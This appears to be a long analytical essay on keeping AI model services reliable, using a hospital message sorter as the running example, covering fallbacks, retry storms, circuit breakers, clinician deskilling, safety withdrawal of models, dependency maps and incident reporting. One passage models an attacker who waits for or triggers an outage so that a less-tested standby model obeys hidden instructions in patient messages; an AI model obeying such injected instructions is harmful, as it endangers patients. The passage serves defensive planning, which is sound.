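AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* explains why Amazon almost never uses fallbacks. It distinguishes *failover*, which repeats the task on another copy of the same service, from *fallback*, which uses a different mechanism. By these definitions, switching to a second copy of the hospital group's model on another cloud is failover, and switching to the keyword rules is fallback.

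The article's main example is an outage of Amazon's shopping site around 2001. The site showed shipping speeds, which each web server read from a cache, a store of recent answers. If the cache failed, the server queried the supply chain database directly. This worked for months, until the caches all failed at about the same time, every server queried the database, and the database locked up. The whole site went down, and so did Amazon's fulfilment centres worldwide, which needed the same database. Without the fallback to the database, customers would only have lost the shipping speeds.

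AWS prefers to spend effort on making the main system more reliable rather than on building a fallback, for several reasons. Engineers can't easily test a fallback under realistic conditions, and a bug in it may go unnoticed for years because it rarely runs. The fallback can also fail or put a sudden load on another system.

Engineers at the delivery company DoorDash, by contrast, recommend fallbacks because retries and spare servers don't help when the communication link is down. Amazon's outage contradicts their claim that a fallback path ensures success whatever happens to the primary path.

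AWS's preferred remedy is less useful to the hospital group, which rents its model and can't make it more reliable. But Amazon's outage helps show that a fallback is dangerous when it suddenly burdens something other services need. Keyword rules on the group's own computers don't do this, but a queue of messages for staff to read can. If managers pull nurses off the wards to read them, the failure spreads to the wards, as Amazon's spread to its fulfilment centres.

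AWS also advises running the fallback all the time, so that engineers find its faults on ordinary days. The group could send 2% of its messages, or 200 a day, to the second model. At the error rates above, this would add about six wrong labels a day. The group could also run the keyword rules in shadow mode and compare their labels with the nurses' graded sample.

### How retries keep a service down

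A program that gets no answer usually tries again. Retrying works well when failures are brief and unrelated, but it can turn a short fault into a long outage.

Suppose a model provider's service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. Customers' programs wait ten seconds for an answer, then retry up to three times. The service handles requests in order of arrival and doesn't check whether the sender is still waiting. Then a fault stops the service for 30 seconds.

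| Seconds since the fault began | Attempts arriving per second | Attempts waiting at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 800 | 8,000 |
| 10 to 20 | 1,600 | 24,000 |
| 20 to 30 | 2,400 | 48,000 |
| 30 to 40, after the repair | 3,200 | 70,000 |

When the service restarts, it has 48 seconds of work waiting, so every new attempt times out before the service reaches it. Each request therefore produces four attempts, for a total of 800 × 4 = 3,200 a second. The service works at full capacity on requests that customers' programs have abandoned. The original fault has gone, but the backlog grows by 2,200 attempts every second. To shrink it without changing the retries, the provider would have to cut new requests below 250 a second.

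This result depends on the wasted work. If the repaired service kept a short queue and rejected the excess using almost no capacity, it would return 1,000 useful answers a second. That is more than the 800 new requests arriving each second, so the service would recover despite the retries.

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term *metastable failure* for an overload that sustains itself after its trigger has gone. The paper distinguishes a *stable* system, which recovers from a temporary overload by itself, from a *vulnerable* one, which works normally until a large enough shock causes such a failure. The engineer Marc Brooker (2021) welcomes the paper but thinks it overstates its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew of similar problems.

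Operators often accept vulnerability because it is cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the service can handle 3,000, but if the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures, including four each at AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. The outages lasted from 1.5 to about 73.5 hours. Retries sustained more than half of them, and in over 55% engineers recovered by directly reducing the load. Many reports gave few details, so the researchers had to use their judgement. The study is good evidence that metastable failures recur, but it doesn't show how common they are, because companies mostly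 publish reports on severe incidents.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) reproduced a retry storm in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*. Their simulated server could process 35 requests per time step and normally received 30. It recovered from a small surge in demand, but after a larger one the backlog grew without limit. They attribute the failure to the combination of a client that retries and a server that works through its queue, each of which behaves sensibly alone. Retrying at growing intervals, known as *exponential backoff*, eliminated the failure. Giving original requests priority over retries also worked, without the extra delay. They note that capping the number of retries isn't enough, which is consistent with the three-retry example.

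In the example, some remedies work much faster than others:

| Change | Result after the 30-second fault |
|---|---|
| Reject excess requests at once | Answers arrive in time within seconds |
| Serve original requests before retries | Answers arrive in time after just over a minute |
| Limit retries to 10% of requests | Load falls to 880 a second, and answers arrive in time after just over two minutes |
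| Delay the retries | Works only if the delays outlast the backlog, which takes over a minute |

Background services like the message sorter can often wait several minutes between retries, because nobody is waiting at a screen for the result. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* also recommends randomising these delays, because programs that fail at the same time would otherwise retry at the same time.

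Google also warns against retrying at several layers. If the hospital group's queue software, its gateway and the provider's software each make up to four attempts, one message can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls to a failing model, so only one layer should retry.

Customers who switch providers during an outage can overload the provider they switch to. If two providers each receive 800 requests a second and can handle 1,000, and one fails, moving half of its traffic to the other raises the other's load to 1,200. Tauschek raises this as a possible factor in the overlapping outages of September 3, 2026, though no public evidence confirms it. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining queueing models, simulations and service emulators to predict when a service is vulnerable. A provider could use such tools to decide how much spare capacity to keep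 for a rival's customers.

### Circuit breakers and load shedding

A *circuit breaker* is software that counts a service's recent failures and, once they pass a threshold, returns an error immediately instead of calling the service. It can then allow an occasional test call to check whether the service has recovered. According to Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, engineers hope this will keep the caller from wasting resources on calls that will probably fail and let it offer a reduced service in the meantime.

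A few stuck requests can block most of the others, as an example from Google shows. A group of servers has 1,000 worker threads, each of which handles one request at a time. At 1,000 requests a second and a tenth of a second per request, 100 threads are busy. If 5% of requests started to hang until a 100-second time limit, those 50 requests a second would need 50 × 100 = 5,000 threads, five times as many as exist. The servers could then complete only about 20% of requests, although 95% would have worked. A shorter time limit prevents this, but it is harder to set for a reasoning model, which may legitimately need a minute for a difficult message.

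Brooker objects that large services usually fail in part, and that a circuit breaker can turn a partial failure into a complete one. Suppose one of the provider's ten server groups breaks and 10% of the sorter's calls fail. A breaker set to trip at 5% also blocks the 90% of calls that would have worked, while one set at 20% does nothing. Separate breakers for each server group would solve this, but customers rarely know how a provider divides its servers. A breaker also never trips on plausible wrong answers, because it doesn't count them as failures.

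*Load shedding* means turning away some requests so that a service can handle the rest. Google recommends rejecting requests early, before they use much computation, and starting with the least important. A message sorter can't easily tell which those are, because it doesn't know which messages are urgent until it has labeled them, but the keyword rules can provide a rough first ranking. Google also suggests serving the newest requests first, since people who have waited a long time have probably given up. That suits a search engine, but a patient who wrote an hour ago still needs an answer. The queue software may drop an old labeling request, but it has to keep the message.

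### Weaker safeguards and half-finished tasks

A fallback model can accept the same requests as the main model but lack its safeguards. The hospital group may have tested its main model thoroughly against hidden instructions in patients' messages but tested the standby only for accuracy. Suppose the main model follows such instructions 1% of the time and the standby 20%. If the standby handles a random 1% of messages, the service follows them 1.19% of the time on average. But an attacker who waits for an outage, or causes one by flooding the service, succeeds 20% of the time. The standby therefore needs the same security tests as the main model, however rarely it runs. Tauschek advises testing a backup against real prompts, output formats and safety rules before an incident.

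A weaker model can also be the safer one. When safety software blocks a request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic notifies the user, but a background service may have no one to notify. The switch would then appear only in the queue software's record of which model produced each label.

A failed model call may interrupt an agent several minutes into a task. Suppose an agent moves a patient's appointment by cancelling the old one and then booking a new one. If its model fails between the two steps, the patient has no appointment. If the software restarts the whole task after the booking has gone through, the patient may end up with two appointments.

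Tauschek recommends checkpoints and idempotent operations. A *checkpoint* is a saved record of finished steps, from which the agent can resume. An *idempotent* operation has the same effect whether it runs once or several times. For example, the booking system could give each request a unique number and ignore repeats. The group should also book the new appointment before cancelling the old one, so that stopping between the two steps does little harm. If another model will finish the task, the checkpoint has to describe the work in a form that model can use. A high fault-robustness score doesn't replace these protections, because it covers broken tools but not a model that stops.

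### Whether people can still take over

A queue for staff works as a fallback only if the staff can still do the work. The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021, four centres in Poland introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, then performed colonoscopies with or without it depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with unassisted ones from the three months after, as Zhou (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

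| Unassisted colonoscopies | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| Share in which doctors found an adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Average adenomas found | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Share in which doctors found cancer | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The six-point fall in the detection rate had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. It persisted after the researchers adjusted for factors such as patients' age and sex. The changes in the average number of adenomas and in cancers were not statistically significant. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

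The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall points to "a genuine change in behavior", and that it was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. That pattern only weakly supports their explanation, because an unusually high rate in one three-month period would tend to fall in the next anyway.

The study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI or go without it, and Zhou notes that the two groups of patients differed. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. Busier doctors may have found less because they were tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill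 in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. If a hospital depends on these doctors during an AI outage, a changed habit could do as much harm as a lost skill, though it may be easier to reverse.

A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other direct evidence that AI had weakened clinicians' unassisted performance. A larger Norwegian trial then found no clear loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI, and measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

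| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the AI's removal differed significantly from its starting rate. But the confidence interval for experienced doctors extends to a fall of about five points. Some of the less experienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase. They had also gained practice during the study, which could have hidden a loss.

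Two other studies are reassuring but limited. Okumura and colleagues, cited by Pedersen and colleagues, found that unassisted detection held steady over three years of AI use, though general learning may have contributed. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found better results among doctors who had trained with AI, but they studied only six doctors.

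Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A sudden outage is more like the Polish situation, because staff have been relying on the model until it failed.

Neither study covers years of disuse. The doctors kept performing colonoscopies, but the hospital group's nurses may stop sorting messages altogether, and nurses who join later may never have done it. The daily sample of 100 messages that nurses grade to monitor the model can double as practice. If 20 nurses share it, each sorts five messages a day without seeing the model's labels. That maintains their judgement, but managers still have to arrange for enough nurses to sort 600 messages an hour.

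### Withdrawing a model for safety reasons

The same preparations affect whether anyone can switch off a model that turns out to be dangerous. The argument has four premises:

- Someone may discover a danger serious enough to justify withdrawing a model at once.
- If services can't run without the model, withdrawing it harms the people who depend on them.
- Those who decide will weigh this harm against the danger, and may leave the model running.
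- Working fallbacks reduce the harm.

It follows that a model can be withdrawn for safety reasons only if the services that rely on it can run without it.

Events in June 2026 support the premise that danger can arise suddenly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on June 9. At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, the company received a US government order barring foreign nationals from both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted its controls on Fable 18 days later, as Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and access returned on July 1.

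Anthropic later found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws that Fable had identified in the report that prompted the order. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion. Its review took about two weeks, and officials who must act before such a review ends will sometimes withdraw a model needlessly, which is another reason to make withdrawal less harmful.

We can learn less from this case about harm to dependent services, because Fable had been available for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. Most customers could return to whatever they had used the week before. Withdrawing a model that thousands of services had been built around for two years would be a harder test.

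Suppose the hospital group receives 800 hazard messages a day, and its main model misses 15% of them, the second model 20% and the keyword rules 40% (all invented figures). Someone then discovers that patients can trick the main model into moving them up the queue. Switching to the second model would mean 40 more missed hazards a day, and switching to the rules would mean 200 more. If the rules were the only fallback, a manager might reasonably keep the flawed model. A better fallback therefore makes it reasonable to withdraw a model over a less serious flaw.

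"Only if" is too strong, since the June order took effect whether or not customers were ready. The argument is better as a claim about withdrawing a model without serious harm. A government can force a withdrawal, but that may harm patients, and officials who know this may hesitate to give the order.

Exemptions might also make fallbacks less necessary. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, before the public regained access to Fable. This works when the danger comes from malicious users, because officials can choose whom to trust, but if the model gives wrong answers, an exemption would keep it running in the services where mistakes may do the most damage.

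Critics could object that fallbacks are expensive to maintain for an event that may never happen, but the expense is easier to justify because the same fallbacks cover ordinary outages. Critics could also argue that officials may order withdrawals too often if a model is easier to withdraw. That risk is real, but a working fallback also makes each needless order less harmful.

When companies retire models routinely, customers know the dates in advance and can test a replacement. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026), for example, lists deadlines that include the shutdowns of GPT-5 and o3. An emergency order gives customers no time to prepare, and it may also remove their backup. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so a customer who used one as the backup for the other would have lost both.

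An operator can test its readiness by temporarily removing the main model. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, says employees should then be able to finish the same task without requesting new access or rebuilding prompts. The hospital group could do this for an hour on a quiet morning, with an engineer ready to restore the model, and count how many hazards nurses read late. Success would show that the group can handle a short outage. During an 18-day withdrawal, 180,000 messages would arrive, and nurses would need 1,500 hours to read them all at 30 seconds each. For a withdrawal that long, the group needs a second model that doesn't depend on the first.

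## Dependency mapping: finding what a service relies on

Models from different companies can still stop working at the same time if they share a dependency. To find shared dependencies, the hospital group has to trace what each model relies on and record it in a *dependency map*, which shows the models, software, clouds and sites that each service relies on.

### Building a map for the message sorter

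The group first has to define the service, which here is "a model labels every message within five minutes". The keyword rules and the nurses aren't part of the service, because they take over when it fails.

An engineer follows one message through the system and lists every component that has to work. Settings files, invoices and records of network traffic reveal most of them. Some, such as the certificate that secures a connection or the payment card on a supplier's account, are easy to miss because no message passes through them.

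Next, the engineer draws an arrow from each component to everything it needs, and notes whether it needs all of those things or any one of them. Suppose the queue software sends every request through one gateway, which passes it to model A or model B. The models come from different providers, but both providers rent machines at the same site as well as elsewhere. Provider A checks customers' passwords only at that site. Provider B keeps 60% of its servers there, and the other 40% can't handle its daytime load. Losing the site during the day therefore stops both models.

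Finally, the engineer looks for the smallest sets of components whose loss stops the service, which reliability engineers call *minimal cut sets*. Let Q, G and S stand for failures of the queue software, the gateway and the shared site, and A and B for failures of each provider's own systems. With + for "or" and × for "and", the service fails in the daytime if:

Q + G + (A + S) × (B + S)

Multiplying out the brackets gives A × B + A × S + S × B + S. The middle two terms add nothing, because the loss of the site is enough by itself. That leaves:

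Q + G + S + A × B

The gateway and the site are *single points of failure*, meaning that the loss of either one stops the service. So is the queue software. Neither model is, because the other can take over. Some invented downtimes show how much each set matters:

| Smallest set | Share of time down | Minutes in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Queue software | 0.05% | 65 |
| Gateway | 0.1% | 130 |
| Shared site | 0.05% | 65 |
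| Both providers' own systems | 0.5% × 0.5% = 0.0025% | 3 |

Buying a third model that also depends on the site would prevent at most 3 minutes of downtime a quarter. A direct connection to provider A, for use when the gateway fails, would prevent nearly all of the gateway's 130 minutes.

For larger systems, software can find the cut sets from a *fault tree*, a diagram of the same "and" and "or" relationships. Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in the early 1960s to analyze the launch controls of the Minuteman missile.

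### Backups that work only on paper

A dependency map can list several copies of a component without showing whether the service can run if one is lost. In one outage OpenAI wrote up, cloud maintenance disabled a copy of a database behind an internal identity service. The remaining copies in that region couldn't handle the full workload, so requests slowed or failed, and some ChatGPT users couldn't load their conversations. Engineers restored the service by sending traffic to other regions.

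Two copies of a component may also fail together because the same process can change both. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's 3.5-Hour Outage Failed 75% of ChatGPT Requests*, reports that a single maintenance job on November 21 disabled both copies of a database that OpenAI used to check who was making each request. At the worst point, 75% of requests to ChatGPT and the API failed. A map of the machines alone would have shown two copies of the database and no single point of failure. A dependency map should therefore also include maintenance jobs, administrators' accounts and anything else that can change both copies at once.

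Products that look separate to customers may depend on the same internal service. In another incident, according to OpenAI, a settings update stopped a shared service from retrieving users' data, and requests failed across ChatGPT, the API and the coding tool Codex.

For each pair marked as interchangeable on the map, the group can ask whether one could carry the peak load alone and whether any single action could stop both. It can test the answer for its own components by switching one off, but for a provider's data centre it has to rely on what the provider tells it.

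### Suppliers that customers can't see

Providers often don't name their suppliers in public reports. OpenAI (2026) attributes an outage on July 23 to an unnamed "infrastructure provider" whose maintenance system removed network routes from more devices than intended. The fault disrupted ChatGPT, the API and Codex from 7:44 am Pacific time. Most services had recovered by late morning, but the supplier's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic then began dropping OpenAI's traffic. Services did not fully recover until 2:26 pm.

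OpenAI's supplier was almost certainly Microsoft. Petri's *Microsoft*, an article on an outage in the western US region of Microsoft's Azure cloud, describes the same kind of maintenance error, beginning in the same minute of the same day. Microsoft finished reversing the change at 11:26 am Pacific time, the same time OpenAI says its supplier restored the network. But customers could compare the two accounts only after both companies had published them, too late to choose a better backup.

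In *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage*, Barua (2026) counted 19 other services that acknowledged problems related to the Azure fault. Some took more than three hours to acknowledge them, and 16 still had open incidents after Azure had recovered. Barua's company sells outage monitoring, so it has an interest in showing that such dependencies are common. But he is probably right that 19 is an undercount, because not every service names its cloud. One of the 19 was the monitoring company Datadog, which warned that its measurements of Azure might arrive late. Customers whose alarms relied on those measurements also depended on Datadog, which they might have missed if they had mapped only the service itself.

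### The outages of September 3, 2026

Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages on the morning of September 3, 2026. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that AI outages are common, but that it is unusual for all three services to go down at once.

| Service | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, several models | About 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
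| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:07 | An outage at its Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | About 14:43 | About 15:17 for the main fault; 16:55 for the whole incident | A routing error |

Claude's outage affected only some models. Anthropic posted a notice at 13:26 and said 15 minutes later that it had identified the cause. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) preserves Anthropic's full list of affected models, which included versions of Mythos, Fable and Opus but no Sonnet or Haiku models. By 15:25 only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still had problems. Sonnet 5 had a separate fault earlier that morning, from 12:37 to 12:56. A sorter running on a small Claude model might have worked throughout the main outage.

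OpenAI's problems began more than an hour after the other two companies'. A routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT and Codex, and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the times of that error. OpenAI's status page later recorded another period of errors.

SpaceXAI, the SpaceX division that makes Grok, gave the most specific location for the outage, its "Memphis compute center", but did not give the cause. It apologised to Grok's users and to its "impacted compute partners". Elon Musk said the company was acting to prevent a repeat, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Anthropic had not said whether its own outage was related.

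Anthropic is an obvious candidate to be one of those partners. In May 2026 it agreed to rent the whole capacity of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) estimates that the site has as much AI computing power as 276,000 Nvidia H100 chips. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for it. But the apology didn't name any partners, and SpaceX also has a hosting agreement with Google (Fortune, 2026).

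The lease also complicates the theory that one fault in Memphis stopped both Claude and Grok. SpaceX had struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres, partly because of delays between them and mismatched chips, and rented it out instead of using it for Grok. If Anthropic was using all of Colossus 1, Grok presumably ran somewhere else, and a fault inside one building would not explain both services' errors. A single cause would have to be something the buildings shared, such as a power supply or a network link. A dependency map that listed only "Memphis" would not be detailed enough to show whether the two services had such a dependency in common.

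No such connection is known to explain ChatGPT's outage. Cloudflare was rumoured to be the cause, but it told ITPro that its services were operating normally. Others blamed Azure's eastern US region, but Microsoft's public Azure incident history had no entry for that region that day. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* concludes that nobody had demonstrated a shared failure, although a dependency missing from public status pages remained possible. Users also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google acknowledged no incident.

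OpenAI has since marked its incident record "Write-up published", but no later news report appears to have given a cause common to the three companies. Claude's and Grok's outages may have been connected, since they began about seven minutes apart and Anthropic rents from SpaceX, but ChatGPT's was probably separate.

### Whether the overlap was a coincidence

One way to test for a shared cause is to ask how much the outages should have overlapped by chance. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* collected the companies' own figures for the previous 90 days: ChatGPT was available 99.64% of the time and the claude.ai website 99.4%. There are 129,600 minutes in 90 days, so these figures mean about 467 and 778 minutes of downtime. If the two services failed independently, the expected overlap would be:

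0.0036 × 0.006 × 129,600 = 2.8 minutes

On September 3 they overlapped for about 34 minutes, counting only OpenAI's main routing error. The overlap was 78 minutes according to the times on the two status pages. Both figures are far above 2.8, which seems to be strong evidence against independence.

But 2.8 minutes is an average over many quarters. Outages come in blocks, so most quarters would have no overlap and a few would have a long one. Suppose each service had eight outages in 90 days, averaging 58 minutes for ChatGPT and 97 for Claude. The chance that some pair would overlap for at least 34 minutes is then about:

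8 × 8 × (58 + 97 − 2 × 34) ÷ 129,600 = 4.3%

That is about one in every 23 quarters. Adding Grok makes three pairs of services, and if its record resembles Claude's, at least one pair would overlap for that long in roughly one of every eight quarters. People also do this calculation only after noticing an overlap, which makes a coincidence look more remarkable than it is.

All three failing together is harder to explain. On the same assumptions, three independent services would all be down at once in only about one in 1,600 quarters. This makes the possible link between Claude and Grok more plausible, because if one fault stopped both, only ChatGPT's outage would have to be a coincidence.

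Partial outages make all of these calculations unreliable. If the companies count a period in which a fifth of requests fail as a fifth of an outage, 467 minutes of downtime could represent 2,333 minutes of partial failure, and Claude's 778 minutes could represent 3,888. The services would then be partly failing 1.8% and 3% of the time, and independent faults would overlap for about 70 minutes every 90 days. An overlap of 34 minutes, or even 78, would be unsurprising even if the faults were independent. Small incidents may be frequent, since OpenAI logged 36 in July and 19 in August.

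Failures may also cluster without any shared supplier. If both companies' outages always fell within the same eight busy hours of the day, the expected overlap would triple to 8.4 minutes. The published figures also have problems. OpenAI's status page listed Codex as 100% available for the 90 days, although OpenAI had recorded errors in Codex on July 23 and September 3.

A message sorter uses the APIs, so figures for chat services are also the wrong ones to use. OpenAI reported 99.94% uptime for its APIs and Anthropic reported 99.5%, so the expected overlap between their outages is only about 23 seconds in 90 days. OpenAI's notice on September 3 listed components of ChatGPT and Codex but not the API, so a hospital group that switched from Claude to OpenAI's API that morning might have continued to label its messages.

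The group could get better evidence by sending a short test request to both of its models every minute for a year and counting the minutes when both fail. The count would measure the risk that matters to the group, though it wouldn't show the cause. As CircleID points out, separate failures at the same time cause much the same trouble as a shared failure for a customer whose only plan is to switch providers.

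### Bills of materials

Several tools already record parts of a dependency map. A *software bill of materials* lists a program's components, with their versions and suppliers. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a small event-logging program used in thousands of other products. Many companies had to search to find out which of their products contained it. They could have looked this up if they had kept an up-to-date bill of materials for each product. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most digital products to keep one from December 2027, but not to publish it.

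An ordinary bill of materials shows very little for a company that rents its model. The hospital group's would list the small program that connects to the gateway, but not the model, cloud or site behind it. CycloneDX, one of the two main formats, can also list outside services if whoever writes the file knows what they are.

An *AI bill of materials* also lists the model, the model it was built from and the training data. CycloneDX and its main rival, SPDX, both support this. Such a list would help the hospital group see whether two products share a base model and are therefore likely to give the same wrong answers. However, developers of commercial models have reasons to keep their training data secret, and even a complete list wouldn't show where the model runs or how much spare capacity it has.

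### Registers of suppliers

Financial regulators have gone further, because one supplier's failure could stop many banks from operating. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology service contracts and the important subcontractors behind their most critical functions. The register also records whether the firm could replace each supplier.

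Regulators can combine the registers to find suppliers that many firms share, even if no single firm could see the pattern. In November 2025, the European supervisory authorities published their first list of 19 critical providers, which they can inspect and question directly. The list included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and the data-centre operator Equinix, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. A model company can stay off such a list if banks use its models mainly for minor tasks or reach them through a cloud company that is already listed.

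The register mainly maps contracts. It records the country where a supplier stores and processes data, but not the building, and it can't show whether a provider's other sites could carry the load. It can also be out of date. Anthropic signed a lease for Colossus 1 in May 2026, so a map drawn in April would have placed Grok there, not Claude. Authorities collect the registers once a year, so a lease like that might not reach them until the following spring.

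The UK's regime for critical third parties could reveal more about each supplier, though it would cover fewer suppliers. A company must map the people, technology and other suppliers behind each service that matters to the financial system, but only after the Treasury designates it. The rules took effect in January 2025. A year later, Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any companies.

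In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from the world's major economies, published a report on monitoring the use of AI in finance, with a case study on the companies that supply generative AI. The board proposed tracking how many firms depend on a supplier, how critical the service is, and how easily the firms could switch. It can't force suppliers to disclose anything, and it acknowledged that national authorities were at an early stage and lacked comparable data.

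None of these registers covers the hospital group, so it has to negotiate for the information. A large group could make answers a condition of its contract, but a small clinic has little power to negotiate. The most useful question is whether the provider could still serve the group's peak load after losing any one site, because a register leaves out spare capacity.

### Whether a map helps attackers

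Critics could object that a public dependency map would also help attackers choose targets. An attacker who wants to disrupt many hospitals at once would learn which gateway or site to attack, and might find that all of them depend on a small, poorly defended supplier. Collecting the maps in one place also gives attackers a reason to steal them.

But attackers can find much of this already. Epoch AI publishes satellite images of Colossus 1 with estimates of its power use, and journalists have reported who rents it. Determined attackers can also study network traffic and job advertisements. The hospital group is less likely to spend weeks on such research, so secrecy may leave it knowing less than its attackers. The group also needs the map to deal with ordinary faults, and none of the companies attributed the outages of July 23 or September 3 to an attack.

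The strength of the objection depends on how much detail is published. An attacker learns little from the names of a provider's main suppliers. The location of a site's power connections, or the hospital group's own list of passwords and administrators, would help an attacker much more and should stay private.

Customers can also learn what they need without seeing the full map. Two providers could give their lists of sites to an auditor, who would tell the hospital group only whether losing any one site would stop both models. If the answer were yes, the group would know it needed a different second provider, while an attacker who stole the answer would learn that a weak point existed but not where it was. On September 3, a customer who moved from Claude to Grok could have learned only from the business news that both companies depended on data centres in Memphis for at least part of their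 computing.

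## Incident reporting: how failures become known

A dependency map helps the hospital group find possible failures, but the group can learn about failures that have happened elsewhere only if other people notice and report them. If one customer discovers that a model mislabels messages about insulin, every hospital that uses the model needs to know.

### Incidents, near misses and hazards

An *incident* is an event in which a system's failure leads to harm, directly or indirectly. A *near miss* is a failure that could have caused harm but didn't, because of luck or a later safeguard. A *hazard* is a condition that could plausibly lead to harm. These definitions vary between industries. In aviation, the most serious events are called "accidents", and an "incident" is a less serious event.

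The line "requests for repeat prescriptions are routine" in the sorter's prompt is a hazard from the day someone writes it. If the sorter then labels a message from a patient who has run out of insulin "routine", but a nurse happens to see it in time, that is a near miss. If the patient waits until the next day and needs intensive care, it is an incident.

A chatbot outage that harms nobody is harder to classify. The OECD runs a monitor that collects news reports about AI. One entry, *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage*, describes an outage of less than an hour. According to its AI-generated explanation, there was no reported injury or other significant harm, and Claude isn't critical infrastructure. The monitor still classifies the outage as an incident because it counts the loss of service as harm. Under the definition above, it wasn't an incident for someone who waited.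 But the outage also affected the API, so it could have been one for a hospital with no fallback. Anthropic would have had no way to know which customers were in that position.

Suppose a fault raises the sorter's error rate from 5% to 7% for a month, and nobody links the extra mistakes to the model. The sorter produces 6,000 extra wrong labels. If one in 1,000 of these leads to serious harm, six patients are seriously harmed. Suppose also that about 300 patients a month normally go to an emergency department within two days of a message labeled "routine". The fault raises this to 306, but chance alone moves the number by about 17 in either direction. All six cases are incidents, but even an analyst who counted emergency visits would see nothing unusual.

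### Confidential reports in aviation

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no such power, took over in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has since received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others.

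A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can send NASA an account of what happened. Analysts read it, phone the pilot if anything is unclear, and alert the FAA to urgent hazards. They then remove the identifying details and return the part of the form with the pilot's name as proof that the pilot filed a report. The anonymous account can go into a public database.

In return, the pilot gets limited immunity. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the licence if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the FAA has found no other violation by the pilot in the previous five years. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

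Airlines must report accidents immediately to a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, whose investigators can demand records and examine wreckage. The board can recommend changes but can't punish anyone, and US law keeps its conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages.

### Numerical thresholds in telecommunications

US telephone companies, by contrast, have to report large outages. Under rules that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted in 2004, the general threshold was an outage of at least 30 minutes that potentially affected at least 900,000 user-minutes. An outage that cut off 7,500 users for two hours met the threshold, but one that cut off a million users for 29 minutes did not. Most companies had to notify the FCC within two hours of discovering a reportable outage, send an initial report within three days and a final one within 30 days.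 The FCC kept the reports confidential, partly because they could help attackers.

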